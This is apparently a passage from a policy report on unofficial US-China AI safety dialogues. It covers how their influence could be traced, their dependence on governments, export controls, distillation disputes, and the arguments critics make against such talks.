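A convincing case that a dialogue influenced official talks would start with a dated note from the dialogue containing an unusual idea, such as a specific threshold for reporting an incident. Someone would name the participant who took the idea to an official. A government draft from before that conversation would lack the idea, and a later draft would include it. Ideally, an official with no stake in Track II would confirm that the idea had not also come from elsewhere. None of the AI cases comes close to this standard, and even for Pugwash, historians with access to archives have only some of this evidence.

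It would also help to know which recommendations governments did not adopt. If a dialogue made 40 recommendations and governments later adopted four, its organisers would naturally talk about the four, some of which governments would probably have adopted anyway. A fair test would compare those four with the number adopted by the same governments, over the same period, from 40 similar recommendations in ordinary published reports.

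Most evidence of how ideas reach official talks is secret. Confidentiality rules prevent participants from saying who proposed what, and negotiators rarely publish their drafts. Officials also have a reason to hide where a good idea came from, and the more successfully it is transferred, the less likely anyone is to admit it. A proposal that came out of a private meeting with Chinese experts could be an easy target in Washington, so its supporters there may do better to present it as their own.

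The public can begin requesting the Biden White House's documents on the talks in January 2030, although classified papers may stay closed for much longer. Chinese records may never become available. Until records open, most claims of influence will come from people who took part, as Wiesner's did about 25 years after the test ban.

Organisers could help future historians trace ideas without breaking confidentiality now. After each meeting, they could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of their private notes, a short code that would change if anyone altered the text. If they released the notes ten years later, historians could confirm that an idea was in them from the beginning, but would need other evidence to establish whether it had influenced anyone in government.

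## Political limits and the case against dialogue

A Track II group with a good idea and a trusted messenger still needs a government that will listen. The group cannot commit either country to anything, and it can meet only while both governments tolerate it, since either can refuse visas or tell its own experts to stay home. Some American critics think talking to China about AI is harmful because it gives a rival time, information and a better reputation in return for nothing.

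### Dependence on governments

Scott Kennedy doubts that unofficial talks can make up for missing leadership, and he told KPBS in September 2026 that he already saw "a vacuum". Some participants also find the Trump administration less engaged with the dialogues than its predecessors were. But the administration revived the official AI talks, so it may prefer to deal with Beijing directly.

The Trump administration's signals have been mixed. On 14 September, six days before the first official round, Trump called fears of AI taking over a "hoax", according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. That would give an American official reason to hesitate before championing a safety proposal from a meeting with Chinese experts. Samm Sacks thinks the most useful thing the two governments could do is signal at a high level that they need to address AI safety together. That would require little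 of them and would give officials some political protection.

A willing official may still lack the power to act. Asia Society lists what a government needs for serious talks on frontier AI: the ability to test models, authority over national security, a grasp of industrial policy, diplomatic coordination and access to top leaders. No single institution in either country has all five.

Suppose a Track II group agrees on a joint method for testing whether a model can help design a virus. The group might have to persuade several US agencies to adopt the method, and any of them could reply that the decision belonged to another. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of the US government, and it could judge whether the method works. But it could not make companies use the method, because its arrangements with them are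 voluntary. In June 2026 officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations. The Treasury leads the talks with China, but it has little experience in AI policy, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's staff is small.

The group's Chinese members would face a similar problem. China's Foreign Ministry speaks for the country in AI talks but lacks the technical staff and the rank to direct the agencies that run AI policy. The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network of institutes, some of which test models, but it has no regulatory power.

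This disorder also creates a role for unofficial dialogues. Asia Society finds that American officials, including those at CAISI, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers, several of whom regularly attend Track II meetings. For now, introducing the officials to the researchers may be more useful than sending either government another proposal.

### Chips, copying and the call to slow down

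American export controls limit the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese developers could still rent computers in other countries, but a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts that too. Some operators of overseas data centres that already serve Chinese companies need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computers abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

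The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, eight days before the next planned official AI round. In September Xiao had asked both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. The request suits Beijing, which has more to fear from such restrictions, but it is also practical. A Chinese researcher whose company has just lost its computers may see any American safety proposal as one more restriction. Xi had already complained in July about the "overstretching" of national security in AI, PBS reported.

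MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls out of AI safety talks. They cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants tighter controls but thinks even these would not prevent cooperation on safety. Organisers can leave the controls off an agenda, but the controls can still affect who attends. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has been on the Entity List, an American trade blacklist, since 2025, and Asia Society thinks this would make the academy's participation in official talks awkward.

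Accusations of distillation, or training on another model's outputs, can also put dialogue at risk. In July 2026 US officials accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to build its Kimi K3 model, and Bessent threatened sanctions. Moonshot denies it and credits changes in the model's architecture. Paul Triolo warned in The Standard's *As AI grows more powerful, a US-China feud threatens safety efforts* that Chinese retaliation could derail both the AI dialogue and the presidents' September meeting. Both went ahead despite the dispute.

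Concern about distillation may do more lasting harm to cooperation on testing. Like distillation, safety testing involves sending a model many questions and keeping the answers, so a company worried about copying has a reason to turn foreign testers away. Chinese researchers argue that they cannot properly assess a system without access to it. Asia Society says that people in Washington can easily hear that argument as pressure to hand over sensitive technology.

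The dispute over pace intensified in September because Dario Amodei, in his essay calling for a slowdown, also called for tighter curbs on Chinese developers. Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed the slowdown. The state-owned newspaper China Daily compared the plan to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*.

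Beijing did not dismiss the danger. On the day of the editorial, a Chinese standards body published a framework that described a tendency in AI towards "recursive self-improvement", the same process that worried Amodei. The editorial also welcomed the planned official talks. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* that Chinese experts were still rejecting a slowdown in December, while supporting safety measures and global cooperation.

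The stag hunt described earlier helps explain why a country might accept the warning about AI risk but still refuse to slow down. Each developer got 4 from mutual restraint, 3 from racing alone, 2 from a mutual race and 0 from restraining alone. But a slowdown that freezes everyone's position is worth less to whoever is behind. Suppose it is worth only 2.5 to the Chinese developer. That developer then does better by racing no matter what the American one does, since it gets 3 instead of 2.5 if the American developer restrains and 2 instead of 0 if the American developer races. The American developer can work this out and races too, so both end up with 2, although both prefer mutual restraint.

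Greater trust would not help here, because the Chinese developer would race even if it were certain of American restraint. A different offer might help if it made mutual restraint worth more than 3 to the side that is behind. For example, a limit on a few dangerous abilities could leave China free to catch up in everything else. Track II participants could look for such an offer, and could have told the American companies how Beijing was likely to react to theirs. They would still have had to persuade Washington, where Trump also rejected a slowdown.

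### The critics' case

Kimmel writes that some American policymakers see China itself as the top AI safety risk. They can argue that attending talks requires almost nothing of a government. A government will send people whether it wants to cooperate or only to gain time, so the other side learns little from their attendance.

If Washington puts off a sanction or a new rule to avoid upsetting the talks, Chinese developers gain months to catch up. Kimmel supports talks but accepts that in some areas China almost certainly wants to prevent any change to the status quo. Kimmel also finds a discouraging parallel in nuclear weapons, where China seems to be racing for parity rather than negotiating limits while it is behind. While talks continue, Beijing can present itself as a responsible power, and its delegates can learn what American experts know and fear.

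The two sides might also interpret any agreement differently. In July Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable". An American could take this to mean that AI should be safe for its users, while a Chinese official might mean that China should not depend on foreign technology.

A 2015 agreement also supports the critics' case. The two governments agreed that neither would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to companies. A government accused of breaking this promise could say that it had not known about the theft, or that it had been spying for national security, which the promise did not cover. Kimmel describes the agreement as short-lived and unenforceable.

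Most of these objections are much stronger against official agreements than against unofficial talks.

| Objection | Official agreements | Unofficial talks |
|---|---|---|
| The rival gains time | Serious if a government holds back its own measures while it negotiates | Minor, since no government has to wait for the result |
| The rival gains information | Serious if the agreement requires inspections | Serious if people who build advanced models take part |
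| The rival looks responsible | Serious, because leaders get the publicity | Minor in private, greater if participants publish a statement |
| The sides define words differently | Serious, because each may think the other has broken the agreement | Minor, because participants can compare definitions before anyone signs |
| Earlier promises failed | Serious where nobody can check compliance | Minor, because participants promise nothing on their governments' behalf |

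Even official talks need not cause delay. The United States introduced its rule on overseas computing while the new AI dialogue was under way. MacCarthy and Schonander favour what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action, in which each country adopts safety measures for its own reasons, without making them depend on a concession, and so does not have to wait for the other.

Asia Times reports that some Chinese commentators are suspicious too, and say Washington asked for AI talks because it fears losing its lead. Critics in each country can therefore see the other side's willingness to talk as a sign of weakness, though they are unlikely to both be right.

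Some former officials see access to information as a reason to hold talks. Jeannette Chu, once the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, argues that talks give the United States "visibility into where China is going" with AI, including its successes and failures. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) also quotes her asking whether Americans want to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

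Chu was talking about contact with Chinese officials, but the first part of the argument also applies to Track II. Most leading Chinese models are open, so Americans can study them without meeting anyone. But they cannot learn a Chinese regulator's reasoning that way, and a well-connected scholar may be able to explain it. The second part could easily backfire, because Chinese participants would have good reason to say less if Americans defended the dialogues as a way to find weaknesses to exploit.

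One objection, especially to unofficial talks, is that warnings about AI can make listeners want to build it faster. To explain how AI could cause a catastrophe, a speaker usually has to explain how powerful it could become. Guest and colleagues report that they and people they know have repeatedly seen listeners respond to such warnings partly by wanting their own group to build powerful AI sooner. This evidence is anecdotal, and some of those listeners may have calmed down later. Still, a meeting that left participants more impressed by AI's power than by its dangers could make a race worse. Guest and colleagues suggest that facilitators keep the discussion on safety, but that may not be enough with people whose job is to build AI.

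If governments turn a dialogue's ideas into an agreement, they again face the problems of definition and cheating. Participants who hope for an agreement therefore need to work from the start on how to check compliance, or they may produce another version of the 2015 promise.

Kimmel calls some of the critics' points fair but does not think they rule out cooperation on safety. Kimmel would leave export controls to the economic talks, accept that the two governments will never agree on censorship, and focus on dangers to both countries. Some American politicians agree. James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman, said that China's Communist Party does not want rogue AI agents hacking its water authorities "any more than we do" (Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*).

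That is a good reason to expect both governments to care about such attacks, but a weaker one to expect them to cooperate, since each could try to protect its own water supply alone.

### What participants risk

Guest and colleagues warn that attending a dialogue could damage participants' careers and make their warnings about AI easier to ignore, because some observers may see contact with a rival country as treacherous. Their historical examples come from Pugwash rather than from AI dialogues, so they show that such a backlash can happen, but not how common it is now.

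Kuntz (2024), in *Who's Afraid of the PRC?*, describes how hostility to China's government grew in Congress, which set up a special House committee on competition with the Communist Party in January 2023. Kuntz writes that American policymakers accept that AI is risky, but that nearly all of them seem to consider losing to China a greater risk.

At a House hearing in September 2026, Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, testified that Beijing cultivates relationships inside institutions that shape expert opinion and government decisions. Beijing offers these institutions access to officials, research partners, data and funding, according to IANS's *China targets US AI buildout* (2026). The hearing was about covert influence, which is different from an acknowledged dialogue. But a think tank needs Chinese partners and access to officials to run a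 good dialogue, and a suspicious observer could treat both as signs of covert influence.

Americans who warn about AI may attract suspicion even if they never go to China. When Trump dismissed fears of AI in September, he said the critics were playing into the hands of opponents who "could also be China". People who make this accusation can fault an American scientist both for warning about loss of control and for meeting Chinese colleagues.

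Chinese participants have their own reasons for caution. Xiao wants researchers to be able to join technical discussions without fearing that doing so will make future travel or academic exchanges harder, and says American and Chinese researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet directly. Meeting online or in third countries would help with travel but would do less to ease political suspicion at home.

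Participants may be accused of conducting a private foreign policy if officials think they are negotiating on the officials' behalf, which the Logan Act was meant to prevent. A group that drafts something like a treaty is more likely to raise this suspicion than one that compares safety tests. Keeping the conversation on AI rather than on relations between the countries lowers the risk, but some of the most useful questions, such as what Beijing would want in return for a limit on AI, concern both.

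Participants can also look like agents of whoever pays or employs them. Pugwash suffered from its connection with Cyrus Eaton, and today's foundations and AI companies also have critics. Asia Society reports that in April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because of earlier work at Anthropic. The case did not involve Track II, but someone considering a government career might take it into account before joining a meeting that an AI company supports.

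The suspicion is sometimes fair. According to The Standard, OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied Washington against cheap Chinese models, so their employees would come to a dialogue with a commercial interest in what happens to Chinese competitors. Organisers can disclose such interests and avoid relying on a single funder, but they cannot remove the interests.

A group that includes both hawks and doves is harder to dismiss as naive about China or hostile to it, but only if people know who attended. Organisers who keep the names secret to shield participants from attack lose much of this benefit.
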